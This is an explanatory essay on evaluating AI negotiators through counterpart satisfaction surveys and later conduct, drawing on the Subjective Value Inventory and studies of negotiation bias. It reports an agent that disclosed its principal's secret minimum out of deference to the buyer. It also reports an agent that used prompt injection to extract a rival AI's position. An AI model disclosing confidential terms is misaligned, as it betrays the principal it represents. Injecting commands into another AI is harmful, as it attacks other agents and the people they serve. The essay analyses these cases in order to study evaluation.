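# Judging an AI negotiator by what its counterparts report

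## What a counterpart can tell us about an AI negotiator

An AI negotiator is a software system, now usually a large language model with written instructions, that bargains over prices and terms on somebody's behalf. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such systems for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The systems have varying degrees of freedom. Walmart's settles replenishment terms for cheap everyday items with no human sign-off, while at Maersk a person still approves the final agreement, according to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. The obvious way to judge an AI negotiator is by the money it saves. An evaluator can also ask the people it bargained with, or watch what they do afterwards, but it is much less clear how much can be learned this way.

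Suppose a hotel group pays a family-run laundry $100,000 a year to wash its sheets. When the contract comes up for renewal, the hotel group tells an AI system to negotiate a lower price. After a morning of messages, the two sides settle on $94,000, a saving of 6%. The next day, the hotel group asks the laundry's owner how satisfied she was with the negotiation on a scale from 1 to 7, and she answers 6.

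The hotel group here is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom the negotiating happens. The AI system is its *delegate*. The laundry is the *counterpart*, the party on the other side, which here is a human being but could be another AI system acting for one. Suppose the hotel group would have paid up to $104,000 before switching to a different laundry, and the laundry's owner would have accepted as little as $88,000 before giving up the contract. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $16,000 between the two limits is the *surplus*, the total gain from making a deal. At $94,000 the hotel group gets $10,000 of it and the laundry gets $6,000. A *concession* is a part of the surplus that the delegate lets the counterpart have. (In ordinary speech a concession is any step back from an earlier offer, but here the term refers to how the money is finally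 divided.) If the delegate had held out for $87,000, the owner would have walked away and neither side would have gained any of the $16,000. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an *impasse*.

PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* repeats figures from Pactum, the company behind Walmart's negotiating chatbot: an average saving of 3%, deals with 68% of the suppliers it negotiated with, and 83% of suppliers who found it easy to use. Roughly 75% preferred it to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. These early figures come from Pactum and its customer, and cover only smaller contracts for equipment that Walmart uses itself. Even if the figures are right, a supplier can find a chatbot easy to use, and prefer a deal in days to one in weeks, without thinking any better of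 Walmart.

### What the principal wants besides the price

The hotel group told its delegate about the price, but not about the Sunday last August when the laundry opened specially because a wedding party needed forty sets of sheets. The group would very much like that to happen again, which depends on how the laundry's owner feels about the group. This is the group's *relational interest*, a principal's interest in the counterpart's trust, goodwill and readiness to deal again. Principals often leave it unsaid, just as nobody tells a new purchasing manager not to insult the suppliers.

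The interest can be at risk before the delegate has sent a message. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* notes that suppliers want to compete on more than price, and that those without the contract often suspect the buyer is running an automated negotiation only to put pressure on the current supplier. The interest remains when the counterpart is a machine. In the experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents negotiate with one another repeatedly, assess their counterparts after each game and carry the resulting trust into the next one. A delegate that obstructs one negotiation may well meet a later counterpart that has a record of it.

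How much the relationship matters depends on who the principal is. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company's Claude models acted as agents for 69 of its employees, buying and selling real belongings. One participant, Mark, pointed out that he would be trading with coworkers, so it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another, Brian, wanted his agent to negotiate hard and open with lowball offers. An agent that negotiated in exactly the same way for both men could serve one well and the other badly.

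So the standard has to come from the principal. *Relational fidelity* is the degree to which a delegate protects relational interests as its principal would want, without giving up more than the principal would accept. The counterpart's happiness matters only as far as the principal cares about it and would give something up for it, and how much a principal would give up is itself hard to determine.

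### Faithful delegates and popular ones

In the laundry example, the owner would have answered 7 if the delegate had agreed to $103,000 as soon as she asked. But the delegate would have failed the hotel group it represented, which would be paying more than last year to a supplier who was already content.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give an example with a used car. The seller asks $15,000 and wants at least $12,000, and she instructs her agent to reveal neither her minimum nor that she is keen to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent names $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it. The agent accepts, and adds that the seller is pretty motivated. One imagines the buyer would have given that agent excellent marks. Li and Shi trace the failure to the way developers train language models: the models learn to defer to whoever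 is speaking, which in ordinary use makes them flatter people and in a negotiation makes them fold. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone, so he knows the problem at first hand and also has a commercial interest in it.)

A delegate can also give money away through incompetence. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a simulated supply contract. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest group never did. A counterpart who profits from such a mistake has good reason to report a pleasant experience, even though the delegate was not being generous.

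Suppose instead that the laundry has charged above the market rate for years. The delegate politely points this out, citing three rival quotes, and gets the price down to $90,000. The owner is annoyed and answers 3, but she keeps the contract because $90,000 is still better than anything else she could do with her machines. If the hotel group had decided beforehand that it could accept an annoyed laundry owner, the delegate did exactly what the group wanted.

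Existing tests of loyalty don't help much here, since they mostly look at the principal's money and secrets. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for personal AI agents, counts it as a breach of loyalty when an agent accepts a deal worth less than the principal's reservation value, meaning the value below which the principal would rather have no deal. For deals it also computes a surplus score,

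$$\frac{v-r}{v^*-r}$$

where $v$ is the value of the deal to the principal, $r$ the reservation value and $v^*$ the best value that a faithful agent could have reached. Measure the hotel group's value as the distance below its $104,000 limit, so that $r$ is zero. If $90,000 was the best reachable price, then $v^*$ is $14,000, the deal at $94,000 has a $v$ of $10,000, and the delegate scores 0.71. Every further dollar that stays with the laundry lowers the score, and it makes no difference whether the delegate left the dollar there out of weakness or because the hotel group wants to keep a good laundry. Li and Shi sort disloyalty into six kinds of failure, and needlessly antagonising the counterpart isn't among them. Liang and Xu ask whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, in a game about a single contract. That is fair enough for what they were studying, but it leaves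 the relational half of the job unmeasured, and the counterpart is the natural place to go looking for it.

A delegate can get both money and goodwill. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, ran about 120,000 negotiations between those agents, and had the agents rate each other. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages that tricked the other AI into revealing its position. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the field. But another agent, instructed to prepare at length before bargaining, reached the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for ratings. All of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and the raters were also AI systems, so the exact percentiles probably don't carry over to a laundry owner. Still, a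 counterpart's rating doesn't prove that a delegate got a good price or a bad one.

### Words and conduct

A *counterpart-reported measure* is one that an evaluator takes from the counterpart's answers or later conduct. Two of the four that matter here, satisfaction and willingness to deal again, come from answers. The laundry owner says how the negotiation went for her, or whether she would do business with the hotel group again. The other two, repeat business and disputes, come from conduct. The evaluator looks at whether she bids for the next contract and whether she pays the late-delivery penalty or contests it.

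A counterpart's report is available by the next morning, and an evaluator can collect it even after an impasse, when there is no contract to renew or dispute. But the counterpart gives up nothing by making the report and isn't bound by it. Her later conduct is harder to dismiss because it has consequences for her, but it takes months to observe and has causes other than her opinion of the negotiator. For example, a laundry that depends on one hotel group will keep renewing its contract even if the owner can't stand the group.

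### What goes into a score

The owner's 6 is a single number with several things mixed up in it. A rough way to write this down is:

> reported score = *a* × relationship quality + *b* × concessions received + *c* × the delegate's manner + *d* × the rater's habits + *e* × chance

Each letter is a weight that represents how strongly its ingredient affects the score, and the weights differ from one measure to another. The sum is a simplification because the ingredients affect each other (a fair concession builds trust, for example), but it helps us keep track of what each one contributes.

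The evaluator wants to measure how the delegate changed relationship quality, which is how far the owner trusts the hotel group and would like to go on working with it. An owner who has had eleven good years with the group may answer 6 out of affection for people she met long before anyone switched the delegate on, so it helps a great deal to ask her before the negotiation as well as after.

Concessions distort counterparts' ratings of an AI negotiator because they benefit the counterpart at the principal's expense. Suppose a hotel group uses an AI negotiator to buy laundry services, and each extra $1,000 in the contract price raises the laundry owner's rating of the negotiator by 0.2 points. All else equal, a negotiator that settles at $99,000 will then score one point higher than one that settles at $94,000. A hotel group that chooses its negotiator by supplier ratings will pay $5,000 more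 per contract for that extra point. A developer who noticed this could deliberately build an overgenerous negotiator to earn higher ratings.

Raters may also give concessions very little weight when they can't see what a different deal would have looked like. In Project Deal, some participants' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others' on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet when participants rated the deals' fairness on a 7-point scale with 4 in the middle, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. These participants were rating deals that their own agents had struck, so this isn't quite a counterpart's view, but their ratings were almost the same despite the differences in real money.

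A negotiator's manner is hard to score. Courtesy builds relationships, so some of its effect on ratings should count, but not the part that wears off by the next renewal. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of concessions. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, agents instructed to be warm and friendly got higher ratings from their counterparts, but they also kept less of the value when they reached a deal. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the counterparts were responding to the kind words or the money.

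People who survey suppliers about human buyers have the same difficulty. The accounting firm Plante Moran publishes a yearly index of how suppliers see their working relations with six carmakers in North America. In the *2026 working relations index* (2026), all six improved for the first time in the study's 26 years. Plante Moran points to how far the carmakers absorbed the costs of tariffs and electric vehicles, and to purchasing teams that worked on the relationship because they lacked full control over the money. Noble reports in *Less remote work propels automakers in supplier relations, study says* that more days in the office also helped. The 750 responses gave each carmaker a score, but there are at least three explanations for why the scores changed.

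The remaining influences on a rating are the rater's habits and chance. Some people never give a 7, and an owner who dislikes chatbots will start low whatever the chatbot does. She may also have slept badly or misread the scale. These problems are easier to deal with. Over two hundred suppliers, the accidents mostly cancel out, and if the hotel group assigns suppliers to two delegates at random, the habits roughly cancel in the comparison too. Concessions and manner don't cancel, because they belong to the delegate and recur in every negotiation it conducts, so a bigger survey only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

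### Whether buyers look at this at all

In March and April 2026, the consultancy Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives in North America, Western Europe and Asia/Pacific, all at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to IT-Online's *Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign* (2026), Gartner found that 63% of senior procurement leaders expect AI to improve procurement performance significantly within three years. IT-Online reports that the executives getting the most value from AI measured its impact by savings and also by things such as supplier experience, innovation from suppliers and their own colleagues' satisfaction.

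This is a correlation, and it comes from a firm that sells advice to these same executives. Another explanation fits Gartner's own numbers. Gartner attributes 65% of the difference in value to what it calls readiness, meaning that the department has reorganised its work around AI and written down its policies and decision rules. Among organisations with high readiness, 36% got high value from AI, compared with 13% of the rest. A well-run department probably gets more out of its software and also asks its suppliers how things went, so the two could go together without the asking causing the higher value. Departments that track supplier experience may also misread it. Only 18% of the organisations had fully defined when AI may act on its own and when a human has to approve, so some are presumably collecting supplier scores on AI negotiators whose limits are not fully defined.

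## Measuring satisfaction after a negotiation

A purchasing department that asks its suppliers a single broad question, like the one the laundry owner answered with a 6, gets an answer that combines several things. The *Subjective Value Inventory* (SVI) is a 16-question survey that measures them separately. *Subjective value* is what a negotiator feels and perceives as a result of a negotiation, apart from the terms of the deal. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, developed the survey over four studies, starting by asking people what they had cared about in their own negotiations.

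### How the survey came about

Curhan and colleagues recruited 103 people: 43 undergraduates at MIT, 32 members of the public who answered notices in stations and shops around Boston, and 28 union and management negotiators at a workshop. Each recalled one business and one personal negotiation from the past year, listed everything that had mattered in it, and rated the importance of each item from 1 to 7. Coders sorted the items into 20 categories, including money, saving face and religious duty. The terms of the deal came up most often, but half of the participants didn't mention them. Those who listed both the terms and other things for a business negotiation rated the two about equally important (5.38 against 5.31).

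To find out which of the 20 categories belonged together, the researchers wrote two examples of each on index cards and asked 15 negotiation experts, including professors, mediation trainers and consultants, to sort the 40 cards into as many piles as they liked. For every pair of cards, the researchers counted how many experts had put the two in different piles, from 0 for cards that everyone had put together to 15 for cards that everyone had separated. They used these counts as distances in a cluster analysis, which groups items that are close to each other, and found four groups: feelings about the outcome (the terms of the deal), the self, the process and the relationship. Process and relationship were close enough to form a larger group, which the researchers called rapport. They settled on four groups partly because these were easy to interpret, so another team might have chosen slightly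 different ones.

To turn the groups into a survey, Curhan and Elfenbein drafted 66 questions, and 141 business students at Berkeley answered them about a recent negotiation. They kept four questions per group, choosing ones whose answers were correlated but that didn't all cover the same thing. They then tested the 16 questions on 272 master's students at UCLA, half of whom had just finished a mock salary negotiation while the other half described a real one. If the answers had reflected only a general good or bad mood, a statistical model with a single factor behind all 16 would have fitted well. The model with four factors, with process and relationship grouped under rapport, fitted better, scoring 0.92 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.86 for the single factor.

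### Scoring the laundry owner

The outcome questions include how satisfied the respondent is with her own terms and whether she feels she lost. The questions about the self include whether she lost face and whether she acted by her own principles. The process questions include whether the other side listened to her concerns and whether the negotiation was fair. The relationship questions include whether the negotiation made her trust the other side and whether it laid a good foundation for the future. She answers each question on a scale from 1 to 7 or marks it as not applicable. Respondents are instructed to answer as many questions as they can, even if they reached no agreement.

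Suppose the laundry owner fills in the relationship subscale. She gives a 5 for her overall impression of the other side, a 4 for trust, a 6 for her satisfaction with the relationship and a 6 for the foundation it laid. Her score is the average:

$$\frac{5+4+6+6}{4}=5.25$$

The scoring key in Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu's *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (2005) treats the other subscales the same way, except that it reverses two questions, one of which is whether she felt that she had lost. On a seven-point scale, the evaluator subtracts the answers to these questions from 8, so that a higher number always means a happier owner. Suppose she gives a 4 for her own terms, a 3 for the balance between the two sides, a 5 for having lost (which becomes a 3) and a 5 for whether the terms fit ordinary standards of fairness. Her outcome score is 3.75. She evidently thinks better of the hotel group than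 of the contract, a difference that her single 6 could not show. The key also gives an overall score, the average of the four subscales, which hides this difference again.

### Evidence that the scores mean something

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement, which for a subscale means how well its four answers agree with each other. *Validity* is whether the score measures what its users think it measures. To test validity, Curhan and colleagues had 104 MBA students at MIT negotiate in random pairs over the transfer of recycling equipment between two fictional firms. On some issues one side's gain was the other's loss, while on others both could gain. Every deal was worth a known number of points to each side, so the researchers could compare how students felt with how many points they had earned. The table gives the reliabilities from the survey's development and the correlations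 from the MBA students.

| Subscale | Reliability | Correlation with trust in the partner | Correlation with willingness to negotiate again | Correlation with points scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Self | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| Process | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Relationship | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

*Convergent validity* means that a score agrees with established measures of the same thing. The process and relationship scores correlated with a separate questionnaire on trust and with a question on whether the student would negotiate with the same partner again. The outcome score correlated most strongly with satisfaction with the settlement, at 0.83. The students answered all of these questions after the same exercise, though, so some of the agreement probably comes from people in a good mood giving high ratings throughout.

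*Discriminant validity* means that a score doesn't correlate with things it should be unrelated to. The researchers tested five broad personality traits and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, and found no statistically significant correlation with any subscale. Agreeableness correlated at only 0.04 with the relationship score, so there was little sign that more agreeable students rated the relationship higher. The questionnaire had only 15 questions for the five broad traits, so it could have missed a weak link. The points a student scored also had little to do with the answers. Even the outcome score correlated with points at just 0.25, which means that students had only a vague idea of how well they had done.

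The most convincing test was of *predictive validity*, whether the score predicts something that happens later. Several weeks after the exercise, the students rated their three previous partners as possible teammates for a contest between teams. The instructor formed the teams from these ratings, and the course grade depended entirely on bargaining results, so the students had a reason to choose carefully. A student whose overall SVI score was one standard deviation higher rated the partner 0.42 standard deviations higher as a teammate. The student's own points made no detectable difference. For questions about professional contact, such as whether the student would want this person as a business partner, the SVI figure was 0.55.

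These are respectable results for a short survey, but the feelings and points of both partners together accounted for only 15% of the variation in teammate ratings. The students were also choosing an ally, whereas the laundry owner has to decide whether to negotiate against the same delegate again. Someone who has just bargained you down on price may be the person you want on your side against another team.

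### What happened in later rounds and later years

Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, came closer to her situation by having people negotiate twice. People with higher subjective value after the first round were keener to negotiate with the same counterpart again, but their economic results were not associated with this willingness. People with higher subjective value also did better in the second round, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results.

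The joint result appeals to the hotel group because a larger surplus leaves more for both sides to share. The individual result is more awkward because if a satisfied owner gets more for herself next time, some of that money may come from the hotel group. A principal who accepts less money now to build goodwill hopes to earn it back later, but the larger total in the second round doesn't show which side gets the gain.

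An employer and a new employee bargain over terms and then have to live with each other, much as the hotel group and the laundry do. *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) reports a survey that followed employees over time. Those who had come away from their job offer negotiations with higher subjective value were happier with their pay and their job a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had won had no apparent effect on any of this, even their satisfaction with pay.

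Still, the outcome measured here was intention to leave, and people often stay in jobs they intend to leave. A supplier's stated willingness to deal again can likewise differ from her actual bids. The employees also reported both their satisfaction with the negotiation and their later attitudes toward the job. A cheerful person could enjoy both the negotiation and the job a year later without one having caused the other. Among the MBA students, satisfaction was not linked to personality, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they had negotiated only once, with a stranger, in a classroom.

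### Grading the other side

In all of these studies, the score measures what the respondent herself got out of the negotiation besides money. An evaluator who sends the survey to the laundry owner, however, wants to use her answers to grade the delegate she negotiated with.

There is a good case for judging an AI negotiator by what its counterparts report. In *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, Elfenbein and Curhan argue that negotiators should care how their counterparts feel, because those feelings have material consequences later, and they describe tactics that raise or deplete a counterpart's subjective value. They add that text-only channels such as e-mail, which remove tone of voice and facial expression, probably make those feelings more important. An AI negotiator that works by chat has only text. If a negotiator's tactics can change how the other side feels,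 those feelings contain information about the negotiator.

But the validation doesn't automatically extend to scoring an AI negotiator. The MBA study showed that students who felt better about a negotiation were more eager to work with that partner. It was not designed to show that some negotiators regularly leave people feeling better than others do, which a score for an AI negotiator requires. Nobody in the study was negotiating for a principal who might have objected to what was given up to please the other side.

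The wording causes trouble as well. The SVI asks about "your counterpart", and in a classroom that is the one person in the opposite chair. The laundry owner has been chatting with a piece of software that represents a company she has known for eleven years. When a question comes up about whether the negotiation made her trust her counterpart, she could answer for the software or for the company, and the two answers may be far apart. The relational interest concerns the company. A sensible adaptation is to name the hotel group in the four relationship questions and the AI system in the process questions. The published reliabilities belong to the original wording, so the evaluator should calculate them again after such a change. (There is also the matter of permission. Elfenbein describes the survey as freely available for research and classrooms, and a company grading its purchasing software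 may be doing neither.)

The relationship subscale is the most directly relevant to relational fidelity, since trust and a foundation for the future are close to the definition of a relational interest. The process subscale is relevant too, because an owner who feels that nobody listened to her has a grievance against the hotel group whatever price she got. Process scores also correlated with trust and with willingness to negotiate again about as strongly as relationship scores did. During the survey's development, process and relationship scores correlated at 0.83, or about 0.96 after correcting for measurement error, so an evaluator could reasonably average the eight questions into a single rapport score.

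However, one of the process questions asks how satisfied the respondent is with the ease of reaching an agreement, and a delegate could score well on it by accepting the first offer.

The self subscale mostly concerns the respondent's own behaviour, and it has the lowest reliability of the four subscales. An evaluator has little reason to mark the delegate down because the owner feels she strayed from her own principles. But a delegate can humiliate people, so the evaluator can read the answer about losing face on its own.

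### Why the outcome needs its own column

Satisfaction with the outcome is harder to interpret. It gives the hotel group some evidence about the future of the relationship, since an owner who resents her contract may well look for other customers, and among the MBA students the outcome score correlated at 0.55 with willingness to negotiate again. But the delegate can also raise the score by giving away the hotel group's money.

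Suppose one delegate receives average scores of 6.5 for outcome, 4 for process and 3.5 for relationship, and another receives 3.5, 5 and 5.5 from similar suppliers. Both average 4.67, so an evaluator who reports only that figure hides the difference between them. The hotel group would probably be pleased with the second delegate and alarmed by the first, which seems to leave suppliers happy with their contracts but cool towards the company. *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* offers a more general reason for reporting the scores separately: some influences on a negotiation improve both the economic result and how people feel about it, while others improve one and damage the other.

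Real scores won't separate as neatly as in this example. Outcome and relationship scores correlated at 0.72 in the survey's development, so they share about half of their variation. Perhaps people who like their deal come to like the person who gave it to them, or perhaps a likeable partner makes a mediocre deal look better. The MBA exercise slightly favours the second explanation, because the points a student won had almost no correlation (0.05) with the relationship score. This suggests that making concessions raises relationship scores less than one might fear.

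There are two good reasons not to rely too heavily on that figure.

A study of about a hundred students could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2. The students also had no earlier contract to compare with, while the laundry owner knows exactly what the hotel group paid her last year.

Unlike the psychologists' respondents, the hotel group evaluating the delegates knows the price of each contract. It can record that price beside each supplier's outcome and rapport scores, then compare delegates on contracts that settled at similar prices. If one delegate still has higher rapport scores, generosity is a less likely explanation.

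### How many answers an average needs

The relationship subscale's reliability of 0.88 describes how consistently individual respondents answer its four questions. An owner who can't stand chatbots will give four consistently low answers. To grade the delegate, the evaluator needs to know whether a different set of suppliers would give it roughly the same average.

That depends on how much of the variation in ratings is due to the delegate. Call this share $\rho$. The rest, $1-\rho$, comes from the suppliers themselves and from chance. When the evaluator averages $k$ ratings, the delegate's part stays as it is, because it is present in every one of them. The rest partly cancels, and its variance shrinks to $(1-\rho)/k$. The reliability of the average is the delegate's part divided by the total:

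$$R_k=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The expression on the right is the *Spearman-Brown formula*. Suppose 5% of the variation is due to the delegate. With 20 ratings, the reliability is 1/1.95, or about 0.51. With 100 ratings, it is 5/5.95, or about 0.84.

A reliability of 0.51 means that about half of the variation between delegates' averages is luck in who happened to answer. If a hotel group chooses between two delegates by their average scores, it will pick the one that really leaves suppliers happier only about 57% of the time with one rating per delegate, 75% with 20 and 87% with 100. These figures assume that true quality and luck both follow bell curves.

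The 5% is only an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Share of variation due to the delegate | 20 ratings | 100 ratings | 400 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Research on human negotiators gives some reason to expect a stable contribution from each side. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, 2023), people in groups of four each negotiated with everyone else in their group. Negotiators behaved consistently across partners, but the partner also had a moderate influence, and the two tended to behave alike. A delegate that faces a hostile supplier may therefore have a hostile conversation and get a low mark for it. The match between the two can matter as well. *On the relative importance of individual-level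 characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, by Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, considers whether a negotiator may be especially well or poorly suited to a certain counterpart. A blunt delegate might please a wholesaler who hates small talk and offend a family-run laundry. The formula counts such matches as chance, which is acceptable only if the suppliers in the survey resemble those the delegate will meet later.

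With AI delegates, differences between the delegates could easily account for less than 5% of the variance in supplier ratings. Two delegates that run on the same language model and differ by a few lines of instructions may treat suppliers almost identically. The evaluator can estimate this share by assigning suppliers to delegates at random and comparing the spread between the delegates' average ratings with the spread among each delegate's own ratings. Each rating should come from a different supplier, because repeated ratings from one supplier mostly reflect that supplier. A hotel group with 40 suppliers and two delegates would have 20 ratings for each delegate if everyone replied. At a share of 2%, each delegate's average would have a reliability of 0.29, and the group would have no more suppliers to survey to increase it.

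## What sways human counterparts' answers

With 400 suppliers instead of 40, the hotel group could get a steady average for each delegate, but that average might still reflect things unrelated to how the suppliers now regard the group. The laundry's owner may have heard what a rival charges, or she may dislike having spent a morning haggling with software. Psychologists have studied several such influences, mostly with human negotiators.

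### Expectations and comparisons

The owner may well not be delighted if the delegate accepts her opening demand of $103,000 on the spot, because immediate acceptance makes people think about what else they could have asked for. Using written scenarios and a simulated negotiation, Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec (2002) found that people whose first offer was accepted immediately were less satisfied than people who had to haggle, even when the quick acceptance left them with more money, as Novemsky and Schweitzer recount in *What makes negotiators happy* (2004).

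The reaction also depends on the rater. Kray and Gelfand, in *Relief versus Regret*, ran three experiments on how men and women respond when the other side accepts their first offer, and found that women felt more relief than men.

Software is especially prone to this problem because it can answer within seconds. A delegate that agrees to $103,000 after four seconds could get a lower score than one that makes the owner bargain hard for $99,000, even though the first deal leaves the laundry $4,000 better off.

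People also judge a deal by what others got. Novemsky and Schweitzer had 354 students bargain in pairs over a used truck. Before the students filled in a questionnaire about their satisfaction, the experimenters pretended to start the class discussion too early and asked one pair to announce its price, which was $5,500 in some sessions and $4,500 in others. Satisfaction was the sum of two answers on 11-point scales. Buyers averaged 12.9 after hearing the high price and 11.8 after hearing the low one, while sellers averaged 11.8 and 12.9. These differences, which came from hearing a single price after bargaining had ended, are modest, and neither would quite pass the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

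The overheard price affected the answer about the outcome and the answer about the process in much the same way. So an evaluator can't avoid the problem by using only the SVI's process questions.

People make these comparisons even when nobody supplies them. In another class, Novemsky and Schweitzer asked students how well they thought they had done compared with others in the same role. These guesses accounted for 23% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and 17% in sellers', while the actual price accounted for less than 1% in buyers' and about 6% in sellers'. Students gave their guesses and satisfaction ratings on the same questionnaire, so a good mood may have raised both, but that doesn't explain why the price mattered so little.

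In a third experiment, 265 people at a train station imagined buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110. Novemsky and Schweitzer varied what the buyers learned afterwards:

| What the buyer learns | Average satisfaction (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.68 |
| A friend paid $100 for a similar coin | 7.31 |
| A friend paid $60 for a similar coin | 4.41 |
| The seller would have accepted $70 | 4.73 |
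| The seller would have accepted $30 | 3.10 |

Good news about a friend's price made people happier, but any news about the seller's limit seemed to make them less happy, though the drop from 5.68 to 4.73 could be chance. A follow-up with 155 students suggests why. Those who learned that the seller had gained nothing from the sale gave an average rating of 6.04, while those who learned that the seller had gained $30, the same as they had, gave 2.77. The students evidently minded discovering that they could have paid less, and weren't troubled by inequality in their own favour.

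Suppose the delegate, after signing at $94,000, tells the laundry's owner that the hotel group would have gone up to $104,000. Her contract is worth the same as before, but she now knows she could have gotten $10,000 more.

A delegate can also make an offer look better by choosing what the counterpart compares it with. *Win-Win in Distributive Negotiations* proposes that a negotiator who asks the counterpart to compare an offer with her own minimum can get a better counteroffer and leave her more satisfied. For example, an owner offered $94,000 would see a gain of $6,000 if she compared it with the $88,000 at which she would have given up the contract, but a loss of $6,000 if she compared it with last year's $100,000.

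### The negotiator's name and gender

Some evidence suggests that giving an AI delegate a wo's name or voice rather than a man's could affect how counterparts rate it. Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026), in *People prefer to negotiate with women*, analysed ratings by 231 MBA students, who each took part in up to ten negotiations. On a 7-point scale, the students rated women about 0.2 points higher than men for building trust, fairness and listening. They wanted to work again with 94.4% of the women and 91.9% of the men. Women and men did about equally well economically.

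Even a gap of 2.5 percentage points can add up. Townsend and colleagues simulated negotiators who kept getting opportunities until a counterpart would not want to negotiate with them again. The women averaged about 18 negotiations and the men about 12. This stopping rule is harsher than most markets.

The students could see whom they were negotiating with, so gender stereotypes might have influenced their ratings. To test this, Townsend and colleagues analyzed 1,030 anonymous online chats in which people negotiated over camping supplies. A separate group of readers tried to guess the negotiators' gender from 100 of the chats. When they made a guess, they were right 52% of the time, about what chance would produce. The original participants had still liked female counterparts slightly more, by 0.11 points out of 5.

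Townsend and colleagues then showed these 100 chats to 773 new people, who each read five and imagined being one of the two parties. Some got no information about gender. The rest read that their partner was a woman or a man, but the researchers chose this label at random, so it was often false. In this second group, people liked partners who really were women 0.32 points more, out of 7, and wanted to negotiate with them again 0.34 points more. The label "woman" changed these ratings by only 0.07 and 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Townsend and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove stereotypes have no effect, and the label's effect on how warm the partner seemed was borderline.

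Conduct seems to explain most of the gap in liking, which is reassuring for an evaluator who wants to measure conduct. When the researchers classified every turn in the camping chats, they found that women accepted offers more often, which accounted for part of the gap. The women didn't earn fewer points as a result.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding about first offers. The women's acceptances could come at any stage of a chat, and they helped to explain ratings of the person, whereas people who got an instant yes were unhappy with their deal. A delegate probably gains goodwill by accepting a reasonable offer after some discussion, but accepting the opening demand leaves the owner wondering whether a better deal was possible.

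Changing a text-based delegate's name from Martin to Anna would probably do little by itself. But the readers in this experiment believed they were judging people, and a synthetic voice carries cues that a chat does not. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, cite earlier research in which the gender assigned to an AI shaped how people responded to it as a partner or a manager. A persona may also change the delegate's behaviour, since a language model told to be Anna could write differently from one told to be Martin. In that case the owner would be rating a real difference in conduct, which the evaluator should not remove from the score.

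### Knowing that an AI wrote the messages

The hotel group may want to compare its delegate with the purchasing manager who used to do the job. This is harder than comparing two delegates, because suppliers will usually know whether they dealt with the software or the manager.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient believed wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. The two effects can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who knew who wrote the messages felt equally heard by humans and AI. An AI delegate that listens better than the purchasing manager could therefore get the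 same process score on the SVI if counterparts know it is an AI.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment that isolated the label's effect by using only AI-written replies and varying only the label. People rated the replies labeled as human more empathetic, but the more they suspected that an AI had edited one of these replies, the lower they rated it. Hiding that a delegate is an AI is therefore an unreliable way to avoid the penalty, and it is also dishonest.

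Part of the penalty may have little to do with AI. In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) had people rate messages about a birth or a terminal illness before and after learning who had supposedly written them: a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. People valued a message less both when they thought its source was artificial and when they thought it was emotionally distant. The laundry's owner isn't emotionally close to a purchasing department to begin with, so the owner may mark it down less for using an AI negotiator.

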